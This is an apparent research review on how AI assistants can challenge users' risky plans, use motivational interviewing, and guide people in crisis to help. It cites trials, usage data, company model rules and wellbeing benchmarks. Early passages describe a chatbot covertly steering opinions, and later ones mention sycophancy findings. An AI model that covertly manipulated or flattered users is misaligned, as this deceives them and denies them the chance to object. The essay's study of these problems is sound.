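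Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about the average effect of a nudge after correction for publication bias. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

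Hidden steering did badly partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was only 0.07 SD. The mentions were also brief, averaging around 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open persuasion conversation.

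Differences in timing exaggerate the gap between the open and covert effects. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many of the covert messages were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. A rougher estimate for people who had an opening in the last 24 hours puts the effect of receiving the covert argument at 0.14 SD, which is four times the main estimate but still well below the open conversation's 0.36 SD.

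The trial doesn't isolate the effect of being open, because the open conversation was also longer, more focused and more recent. It does show that hidden steering achieves very little. Users of the covert chatbot were also more likely to say it felt biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by about 0.11 SD. People noticed bias much more strongly in the open conversation, so being open about an objection won't make users like it.

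The better argument for openness is that the user can answer back. If the woman is resigning because her manager bullies her, she can say so, and a sensible assistant will drop its objection. If the assistant instead tries to persuade her covertly over several weeks, she has no chance to correct it or refuse. Because people are poor at spotting false claims, an assistant that may well be wrong should at least make it obvious that it is trying to persuade them.

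These results also suggest that the two sentences added to her letter would have only a modest effect, since they are closer in length to a passing mention of basic income than to the conversation that moved people by 21 points.

Experiments on political opinion are an imperfect guide to how AI affects personal decisions and habits. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, whereas someone about to resign has often been considering it for weeks. Reporting a new opinion on a slider also takes no effort, while drinking less means turning down drinks on many evenings. AI made roughly 37 factual claims in a typical conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' participants. A voter may learn a lot from that many claims, but a heavy drinker usually knows already that alcohol is bad for them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI's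 effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour.

### Confrontation and motivational interviewing

Counsellors have argued for decades about how to challenge people, mostly about their drinking. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) retells a 1983 newspaper story about a company that surrounded an executive with critical colleagues and threatened to fire him unless he got help. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the medical director told him to "shut up and listen".

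The exercise coach in the Bloom trial used motivational interviewing, which takes nearly the opposite approach by drawing out the person's own reasons for change. *Advances in implementation strategies for treatment adherence in schizophrenia* lists its main principles: listening with empathy to the person's doubts, helping them notice where their behaviour conflicts with what they want, not arguing when they resist, and trying throughout to build their confidence that they can change.

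Suppose a man tells an assistant that he is going to stop taking his blood pressure tablets because they make him tired. If the assistant is confrontational, it tells him that this is a serious mistake, that high blood pressure causes strokes and that he must keep taking them. The assistant may be right, but the man is likely to hear himself make the case for stopping as he replies that he feels fine, that his father took the same tablets for years and had a stroke anyway, and that he can't do his job half asleep.

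An assistant replying in the style of motivational interviewing would first say that working while that tired sounds hard, then ask what he hoped the tablets would do for him when he started. He might say that he saw what a stroke did to his father and doesn't want to put his own children through it. The memory of his father is then an argument for the tablets, though in the other conversation it was an argument against them. The assistant can point out that he wants both to avoid a stroke and to stay awake at work, and ask if he'd like to hear how people manage both. If he says yes, it can explain that a doctor may be able to change the dose or the drug, and offer to draft a message asking about it.

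Either way, the assistant should tell him immediately that stopping some blood pressure medicines suddenly is dangerous. A harm floor would probably require that warning. An assistant that did only what the floor requires would leave out the proactive good, which is asking him what he wants.

The method has some of the drawbacks of hidden steering. A counsellor who asks only about reasons to keep taking the tablets is steering the patient towards that choice, even if every question sounds neutral. An assistant can avoid this by saying that the plan worries it before asking any questions.

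### Does the gentler style work better?

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993) reports the most direct comparison, a trial in which 42 problem drinkers got two sessions with a confrontational counsellor, two sessions with a client-centred one, or a place on a waiting list. Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later. The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, but with about 14 people in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

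Confrontation did provoke more resistance, and the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. This may be because confrontation backfires, or because counsellors lose patience with the clients who are hardest to help. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes an earlier study in which supervisors ranked counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The ranking accounted for two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, but this evidence is also limited, because the study had only nine counsellors.

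Research on what clients say during sessions offers a possible explanation. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, a study of a counselling programme for harmful drinking in Goa, found that people did better when they argued less against changing, while arguing more for change made no clear difference. Two meta-analyses of motivational interviewing found the same. People who argue against change may simply be less ready for it, so these findings don't prove that the arguing does harm, but they do give an assistant a reason to avoid provoking the man into defending his plan.

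The evidence that motivational interviewing helps people take prescribed medicines is encouraging but mixed. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacists Using Motivational Interviewing and Patient Outcomes* found positive results in 17 of 22 studies of whether patients took their medicines. In *Medication Non‐Adherence in First Episode Psychosis*, 8 of 15 programmes that used the method reported significant improvements, but most combined it with other help. The schizophrenia review found a clear gain within three months and an uncertain one at six to twelve months. Counts of positive studies also give little information about how large the gains were.

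The method can also fail. *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* pooled the few trials with comparable scores and found an effect on motivation to change of 0.03 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.25 worse to 0.31 better.

There is therefore decent evidence that motivational interviewing works better than doing nothing for some problems, but little evidence that it works better than confrontation. The stronger reason for an assistant to prefer it is that the assistant may be wrong about the user's plan. If the plan is sensible, asking what the user wants still does some good, while arguing forcefully against it can only do harm.

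Nearly all of this evidence comes from human counsellors, and people may react differently to a machine. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing political arguments when they thought an AI had written them. That openness would help an assistant that has to disagree with someone. But Bloom's coach changed people's attitudes and not their activity, so persuading users may not change what they do.

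### A chatbot that left people less sure

One trial did find that talking to an AI led people to hold their plans less firmly. Serena Soh and colleagues had young American adults spend four days on a career reflection programme, in which they chose a goal, picked an obstacle, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this in conversation with GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in writing. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) summarises the results and analyses all 17,930 turns of conversation.

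In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than those who wrote. They also had a weaker sense of purpose and meaning. But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. All these differences were small.

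Doubt is a benefit if the plan was a poor one. A 25-year-old who becomes less sure about law school may save three years and avoid a large debt, in which case a low commitment score would be a good result. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody knows how the careers turned out.

Even so, this doubt doesn't look like the useful kind. People who used the chatbot had explored their plans in less depth than those who wrote, so they had probably not found flaws by thinking harder. The chatbot hadn't pointed out many flaws either. It was instructed to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of them finished the programme without being challenged. In the smaller study, where the instructions didn't mention challenging, the rate was 1.1%. The chatbot praised people in about half of its turns.

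Nepal and colleagues found a more likely cause in the way the chatbot pressed for decisions. When someone hesitated between options, it usually asked them again to decide, and the choices that followed were the most weakly worded in the trial. People who received more requests to decide ended with more doubt, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. The evidence is tentative because this was the only one of 32 such associations to survive correction for multiple tests, and because indecisive people naturally receive more requests. It is consistent with the case for making one offer to the woman with the resignation letter and then dropping the subject.

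The lower commitment was probably a small loss on balance, given the weaker sense of purpose that came with it. It is not evidence against challenging users, because these users were hardly challenged. Developers can't assume a model will challenge people just because it is instructed to. Nepal and colleagues suggest giving a second model the sole job of producing one counterpoint per session, and counting how many of these counterpoints reach the user.

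### Whether the user is better off later

Very few studies follow a challenged user for long enough to see whether the challenge helped. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues waited months, but asked about policies and donations. The three-week trial in which GPT-4o agreed with some people and challenged others gives some evidence that disagreement does little harm to mood, but it was too short to show whether anyone's life went better.

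A useful trial would recruit people who are about to act on a risky plan, give them all the same help, and have the assistant openly challenge the plan once for a randomly chosen half. If the plan was to stop taking a medicine, researchers could reasonably count how many people were still taking it six months later, provided that a doctor had judged the prescription sound. If the plan was to resign from a job, counting changed minds would give the assistant credit for talking people out of good decisions, so researchers would have to ask everyone how their lives were going, including those who resigned anyway.

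Such a trial would need to be very large. If a challenge changes one decision in ten and each changed decision improves the person's wellbeing by 0.5 SD, the average benefit is 0.05 SD, and detecting that takes more than 6,000 people in each group. Few university researchers could find that many people about to resign or stop their medication, but the company behind a popular assistant probably could.

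## Evidence on guiding people to professional help

An assistant that can't judge a user's plan can suggest someone who can, such as a doctor, a therapist or a counsellor on a crisis line. At a minimum, it can show a phone number or a link. It can also address whatever stops the person from calling, for example by explaining that crisis lines rarely send the police. Or it can connect the person to the service directly, by completing a referral form with them or alerting the service.

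Under a harm floor, assistants tend to give suicidal users only a helpline number. Search engines began adding these numbers to suicide-related results in 2010, so people who use an assistant instead of a search engine would be worse off if it omitted the number. Showing the number prevents that harm, and the floor requires nothing more. Developers can also easily display a number and check it. A conversation about someone's fear of hospital can go wrong, and the developer may get the blame, so a strict floor can even discourage such conversations.

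### A referral chatbot in English talking therapy

The best-known evidence on guiding people to professional help comes from NHS Talking Therapies, which offers free treatment for anxiety and depression in England and lets people refer themselves. Some of its services have put a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, an earlier study by the tool's developers, the chatbot collects a person's contact details, symptoms and information about their eligibility, and attaches these to the referral record for clinicians.

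Habicht and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar ones that did not. They reported that referrals rose by 15% with the chatbot and 6% without it. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, reports that referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 without it. The first increase is 17.5%, not 15%. If the services with the chatbot had grown only as fast as the others, they would have received about 32,500 referrals, so the chatbot may account for about 3,500 additional referrals. Using the published percentages, the estimate would be about 2,800.

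Referrals rose most among groups that often have trouble getting treatment. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the researchers' own summary, reports increases of 29% among ethnic minorities, including 39% among Asian and 40% among Black patients. Referrals of non-binary people rose 179%, but this represents few patients because the group is small. The pattern is plausible, since *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that in South London the odds of self-referral, rather than referral by a family doctor, were about a third lower for Black African and Asian patients than for White British ones. Non-binary and bisexual patients often wrote that they liked not having to deal with a human. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, a later interview study, bisexual and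 gender-minority patients also preferred to refer themselves, for similar reasons.

The study was observational. The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have been better at attracting patients in other ways. Habicht and colleagues reply that referrals rose when each service launched the tool, and that the launches came at different times. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot, and held shares in it. Wigmore reports in *City academic authors Nature Medicine article* that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on the study, called for more research on what better access leads to. A later study, *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, was about clinicians. According to that study, when someone reports suicidal intent, the chatbot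 directs them to emergency services and sends the therapy service a crisis alert.

Everyone who used the chatbot had already come to a therapy service's website. The study therefore shows that an easier form may bring in more patients, but it did not test whether people would go to the form if an assistant suggested it. The woman with the resignation letter has not looked for therapy, so the assistant would have to raise the idea first, and could then offer to fill in the form with her.

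### Asking people why they won't call

Koko is an app where people post about stressful situations and other users help them see the situation differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of the app. Software and human moderators then flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, based on their posts.

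All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services. In one version, the app also asked how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% said "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of reasons for not calling and read a few sentences about each. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53%), didn't want anyone to call the police (43%) or felt their thoughts were too intense (31%). For those worried about the police, the app explained that emergency visits happen in fewer than 1% of cases.

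Several hours later, 48.9% of people who got the extra questions said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who only saw the list. But only 41% of the flagged users answered the follow-up. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for every 23 who got the questions. That is a good result for a few taps, if people reported their behaviour accurately. One of the researchers co-founded Koko.

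A Dutch trial did not repeat this result. For *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 visitors to the national suicide prevention helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline. Everyone picked a reason for not wanting to talk, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read advice tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half read general advice.

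Over a third of participants dropped out. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the general group clicked through to the helpline, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored group rated their likelihood of calling later 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that they would call, because even at Koko, 31% of the "very likely" users who answered the follow-up had not used a service.

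The two results may be compatible, perhaps because being asked about obstacles helps more than the advice that follows. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was stopping them, whereas at Koko only one group got any questions. The choice and number of reasons people read about made no detectable difference at Koko. On the Dutch website, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test normally go on to the helpline's contact page, compared with about a third of each group in the trial. Volunteers who finish a study are probably keener than ordinary visitors, so this comparison exaggerates the effect. Still, an assistant could easily ask, "Is anything putting you off calling?"

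A short conversation can also produce a plan for the next crisis. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* randomly assigned 51 teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three single sessions. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that those who made their plan by chat were more likely to use it afterwards than those who made it in person. Each group had about 17 people, so this result only justifies running a larger trial.

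### Do helpline banners lead to calls?

Researchers know little about the effect of the banners themselves. Everyone in the Koko trial saw the list of services, so the trial can't show what the list achieved. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) tested a short exercise inside social media and noted that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms show them automatically.

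*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) compared Google, which showed helpline notices in Hong Kong and Taiwan, with Bing, which did not show them there. People who had made a suicide-related search were about as likely to make another on either search engine. In places where Bing did show notices, 38.6% of people who clicked on one searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who did not click. The notices did not seem to do harm, but their effect on later searches was at most small. The study did not measure calls to helplines, which people can make without clicking on a notice.

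Calls are the more useful outcome. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites American reports that banners increased calls by 10% in some cases. That is close to the effect of a week-long media campaign in Oregon, for which *Breaking the silence suicide prevention media campaign in Oregon* (Gould, 2024) found 2,488 calls to the national lifeline over 30 days, 9% more than the 2,283 expected.

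Onie and colleagues also ran their own advertisement for the American lifeline. Google displayed it 16,505 times in 16 days, and it led to 664 clicks and 101 calls (about six per 1,000 views), at about $14 a call. Some of those people would have called anyway. In a second campaign, in Australia, people whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts clicked on the advertisement less often (3.5%) than people already searching for help (6.3%), so displaying a helpline number may be less effective for the people who most need to call.

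### Alerts to a trusted person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult name a friend, relative or carer, who must accept within a week. It adds to the local helpline numbers that ChatGPT already showed. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case. If they agree that the risk looks serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message doesn't quote the chat.

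The feature extends a system that alerts parents when a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many people have signed up, how often the system sends alerts or what happens afterwards.

A friend is a sensible person to alert. In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 8.9% of adults reported a mental health crisis in the past year, and 72.6% of those adults sought help. Of those who sought help, 39.8% turned to family or friends, but only 17.5% contacted 988, the national crisis line. However, someone has to set up the feature before a crisis, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

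Review also takes time, and OpenAI aims to finish each one in under an hour, while Koko's moderators took 77 seconds on average. Limbic's crisis alert goes to a mental health service that already expects to hear from the patient, whereas ChatGPT's Trusted Contact alerts a friend. This does more than giving the user a helpline number, but the friend may not know what to do, so OpenAI's message links to guidance.

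### Overload, false alarms, privacy and people who leave

More referrals do little good if no clinician is available to see the patients. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports waits of up to 100 weeks at Hong Kong's public psychiatric clinics. In *Seeking help for mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, NHS phone lines and emergency mental health services fell short of what people expected, and some people were assessed but got no help. When a service is full, helping a new patient makes others wait longer, which offsets part of the benefit. Habicht and colleagues found no sign that the extra referrals made patients less likely to get an assessment. That is reassuring for England, but it may not hold where queues are longer. An assistant can at least keep helping people while they wait.

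False alarms are a bigger problem for a general-purpose assistant than for a mental health app, because a far smaller share of its conversations involve a crisis. In tests, Koko's software caught 64% of posts that suggested a crisis and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. Suppose an assistant used equally accurate software on a million conversations, of which 1,000 involved a crisis. It would catch 640 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms, or about 31 for each crisis it caught. Predicting who will harm themselves is harder still. A review reported by Scimex (2025) found that machine-learning tools for this task did no better than traditional questionnaires and had substantial false positive rates.

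Some alarms that seem false turn out to be real. About a third of the people Koko flagged said they were not in crisis themselves, either because the software was wrong or because they had written about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up, more than 40% of this group and of the others said they had used a crisis service. The harm from a mistake also depends on what the assistant does next. Showing someone a phone number they don't need wastes a few seconds, but messaging their mother unnecessarily could do lasting damage, so it makes sense to require human review before sending such a message.

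Human review reduces users' privacy, because strangers at a company have to read what they told a chatbot. Users may also fear what a crisis line will do. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) accuses the American crisis line of violating callers' consent, and criticises location tracking, police involvement and forced hospitalisation. These interventions may be rare, but Koko's users commonly gave fear of the police as a reason not to call. An assistant should therefore tell people what a service might do without their agreement, even if that deters some of them from using it.

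A referral can also feel like a dismissal. According to *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, suicidal people have found formal online help impersonal and short of new advice, and it sometimes left them feeling hopeless. Someone who just wants to chat may close the app when it answers with a phone number. Neither the Koko trial nor the Dutch one tested an assistant that stops talking and only redirects people, but both suggest that people aren't annoyed by being asked about their reluctance. About three-quarters of Koko's users rated its help as good in both versions, and the Dutch visitors were slightly more satisfied with the tailored advice. Koko also let people keep using the app after showing them the list, which is probably the safest approach for an assistant.

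### From a referral to a person helped

An assistant's referral leaves a person better off only if they contact the service, are accepted, turn up and stay long enough, and the treatment works. The Limbic study counted only how many people contacted the service.

Many people who are referred to professional help don't go on to use it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, describes a study of callers to the American lifeline in which 44% of those referred for mental health care went on to use it. The main obstacles were cost, availability and people's own attitudes. The Mindsurf trial shows that an app can also lead people to professional help indirectly, since its users saw therapists more often although hardly any used its referral feature.

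Calling a crisis line may itself help someone in immediate danger. Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, reports that nearly 98% of suicidal callers said their call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what those callers would otherwise have done, but data on suicide deaths provide some further evidence. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* describes a study in which youth suicides fell below the expected number after the 988 number was introduced. The gap was larger in the ten states where calls rose most, and England saw no similar change. The states may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

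The benefit from longer treatment depends on how many people complete each step towards it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an assistant's questions worked as well as Koko's on 1,000 people in crisis. By the cautious count, 44 more of them would contact a service. If the service referred all 44 for treatment and 44% went, 19 people would get it. Cuijpers and colleagues found that therapy left people 0.63 SD better off on average than ordinary care. If each of the 19 gained that much for six months, the total would be about 6 SD-years. This excludes any lives saved, which could easily matter more.

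An assistant's referral may bring treatment forward by more than six months. In *Effectiveness of General Practitioner Referral Versus Self-Referral Pathways*, a study of guided online therapy, patients had lived with their symptoms for an average of 10 years. Both self-referred and doctor-referred patients improved. If an assistant's referral brought effective treatment forward by two years for each of those 19 people, the benefit would be about 24 SD-years instead of 6.

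## What users bring to assistants, and how assistants respond

The total benefit of coaching, referrals and challenges depends on how many users are in situations where they would help. AI companies have published several estimates, but some count messages, some count conversations and others count users. If every user sent 50 messages a week, including one about health, health would make up 2% of messages but involve every user.

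### Requests for advice and support

The largest dataset comes from OpenAI, which uses a language model to sort a million ChatGPT messages a month by topic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, with 28.1% of messages. This category is much broader than personal advice, since it also includes tutoring, how-to questions, and health and fitness. The sample covers adults with personal accounts but excludes anyone who has refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, and those people may well have the most private things to discuss.

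The figure is far smaller for a narrower category. Social and emotional topics accounted for about 2% of use in OpenAI's 2025 study *How people are using ChatGPT*, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. But users seek life advice in about 15% of conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times. Nearly half of those conversations are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's researchers warn that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

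Counting conversations instead of messages is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 15%, since personal conversations would have to be far shorter than others to produce it. Many questions about work, money and health probably count as life advice in the internal document but fall into other categories in the 2025 study.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a stricter definition. The researchers filtered a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left about 639,000, and counted only those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Requests for guidance on relationships were therefore about 0.7% of Claude conversations, compared with perhaps 7% for ChatGPT. The different definitions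 probably explain part of the gap, but Claude's users may also be more likely to use it for work.

Shares of users are much higher. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* also reports that 7 in 10 healthcare conversations with ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours. If clinics open from nine to five on weekdays, about 64% of a typical person's waking hours fall outside clinic hours, so the 7 in 10 figure is weak evidence that these users have nowhere else to turn.

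*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. The share was almost half among users with severe psychological distress.

Roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month, according to a nationally representative survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In figures for how many people have ever used AI in some way, someone who did so once counts the same as someone who does so every night, so these figures can't be compared with shares of conversations.

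Estimating the forgone benefit requires the share of users with an occasion, which none of these figures measures. They count requests, which a floor-only assistant already answers. The woman who wanted a resignation letter would appear in OpenAI's data under writing, but her sleep and drinking would not appear. So the published shares mostly count people for whom an unrequested offer would add little, and miss many of those for whom it might add a lot. A company could count the missing group by having its classifier look for problems that users mention while asking for something else.

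The Anthropic study helps in deciding whether to suggest a therapist or offer coaching. In 22% of the conversations about personal guidance, people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from friends, family or a professional. Others told Claude they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. Suggesting a therapist to those people is nearly useless unless the assistant knows of a free one, but coaching might be worth more to them than to anyone else.

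### Signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of mental health emergencies among ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. heise's *ChatGPT* reports signs of possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Digit.fyi reports signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages.

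These percentages are small, but more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent has not changed since 2025, it amounts to about 1.5 million people each week. This figure cannot be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear in more than one week.

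Even a low rate of false alarms can inflate estimates of something this rare. But the true figure could also be higher than estimated, because people in trouble often don't say so plainly.

About one weekly ChatGPT user in 670 shows explicit signs of suicidal planning, whereas almost a third of AI users in the survey that Gawel describes have sought help with their mental health at some point. Most people who are struggling are in no immediate danger. A rule that concentrates on preventing catastrophe will therefore do little for them, although trials such as Mindsurf's found a benefit in this group.

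### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On paper, both companies want their assistants to do more than avoid harm. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have and which it also uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing as well as what they want at that moment, and not to flatter them or try to make them depend on it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

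Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default share relevant information even when the user hasn't asked for it, unless something outweighs this, such as the information not being useful enough. Anthropic also lists needless caveats, and lecturing or moralising when nobody asked, as forms of overcaution. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice. Anthropic regards failing to help as a real loss, even when it is justified.

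OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, which it revises regularly. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI is more wary of an assistant with aims of its own. Models may consider OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity when they interpret their instructions, but they should not set out to benefit humanity directly unless someone tells them to, because OpenAI sees a danger in a system that pursues its own idea of the good. The document's first general principle is to maximise helpfulness and freedom for users, which leaves little room for paternalism.

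Even so, parts of the Model Spec go beyond avoiding harm. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. In conversations about mental health, it should let people talk instead of shutting the subject down, and suggest further support where appropriate. OpenAI also asks its models to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation.

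Both companies' rules would therefore allow an assistant to write the resignation letter and add two sentences about her sleep and drinking. Both would also fault an assistant for withholding the letter or nagging her afterwards. Neither requires an assistant to offer a plan for the next six weeks or check whether she followed it. The rules cover single remarks fairly well but mostly leave out sustained coaching, which has stronger evidence of benefit.

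Companies also shape models by means other than written aims. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that most alignment work still concentrates on preventing harm. Filters and refusal training can only remove bad replies. Training a model on written principles could in theory teach it to be good for people, but they think current versions of this training lean towards safety constraints. They say this leaves a large region of behaviour that is "not-unsafe" but has no particular aim. A company could sincerely ask its model to care about users' long-term wellbeing and still end up with one that does little more than avoid harm, if the company measures only harm.

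### How assistants behave in tests

Assistants' responses to emergencies can improve quickly when a company works on them. GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in 27% of test conversations about psychosis or mania before an update in 2025, and in 92% afterwards, according to heise.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Mpathic, the company that ran the tests, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each lasting 10 to 15 turns. A second set of tests covered eating disorders, including cases where the user presented the problem as discipline, fitness or healthy eating. Missing subtle problems matters more when an assistant is meant to offer help proactively than when it is only meant to avoid harm, because it can't offer useful help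 with a problem it hasn't noticed.

Anthropic gives an example of a model noticing a problem the user hadn't asked about. Someone asked Claude whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The woman with the letter would need roughly this kind of small, proactive help. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, and Anthropic still found excessive agreement in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships.

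Other tests try to score support for wellbeing in general. Hilliard and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. The benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven areas of life, including relationships, finances, meaning and faith. Some questions have a correct answer, and language models grade the replies to the rest. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a high score in one area makes up less for a low score in another than it would in an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, below the researchers' target of 90.

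HumaneBench, which Building Humane Technology released in late 2025, has about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Three language models judge each reply against principles that include respecting the user's attention and protecting their long-term wellbeing. Each tested model answered the scenarios under its usual settings, with an instruction to put wellbeing first, and with an instruction to disregard it. All scored higher when told to put wellbeing first, and about two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it.

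The first of those results suggests that assistants could have done more than they did by default. But the difference in scores doesn't show that users missed out on a benefit. In the British trial of personal advice, an instruction drawing on therapy methods also changed what GPT-4o wrote, yet people who received those replies were no better off two to three weeks later. The second result is more alarming because many companies build products on these models and write their own instructions, so how well a model supports its users' wellbeing may depend on who sets it up.

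Both benchmarks date from 2025, and newer models may score much better. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026, is meant to test more ordinary situations, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI says that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which is consistent with Laukkonen and colleagues' complaint about harm-based testing.

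When a language model grades the replies, the score measures how well they match what the grader counts as a supportive answer. The grader may share the tested model's faults, particularly if one company made both, and may reward a warm tone or extra length. Suppose an assistant adds its two sentences to the resignation letter and the grader gives it full marks for noticing the drinking. The score would be the same whether the woman booked an appointment with her doctor or rolled her eyes and closed the app. The Anthropic researchers, who also used a model as grader, checked a small subset of its judgements by hand, which helps catch misclassified conversations but can't show what people did next.

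### AI advice compared with Reddit's

Using human judges solves some of these problems. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice with advice from strangers online. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the highest-rated human reply, another well-rated one, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, judged the replies without knowing who had written them. They scored each reply on six statements, for example that it was clear or likely to be effective, and then ranked the four.

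Both models ranked above the best human replies, and their lead grew when the judges considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. The judges preferred the AI replies even though they recognised them as AI more easily.

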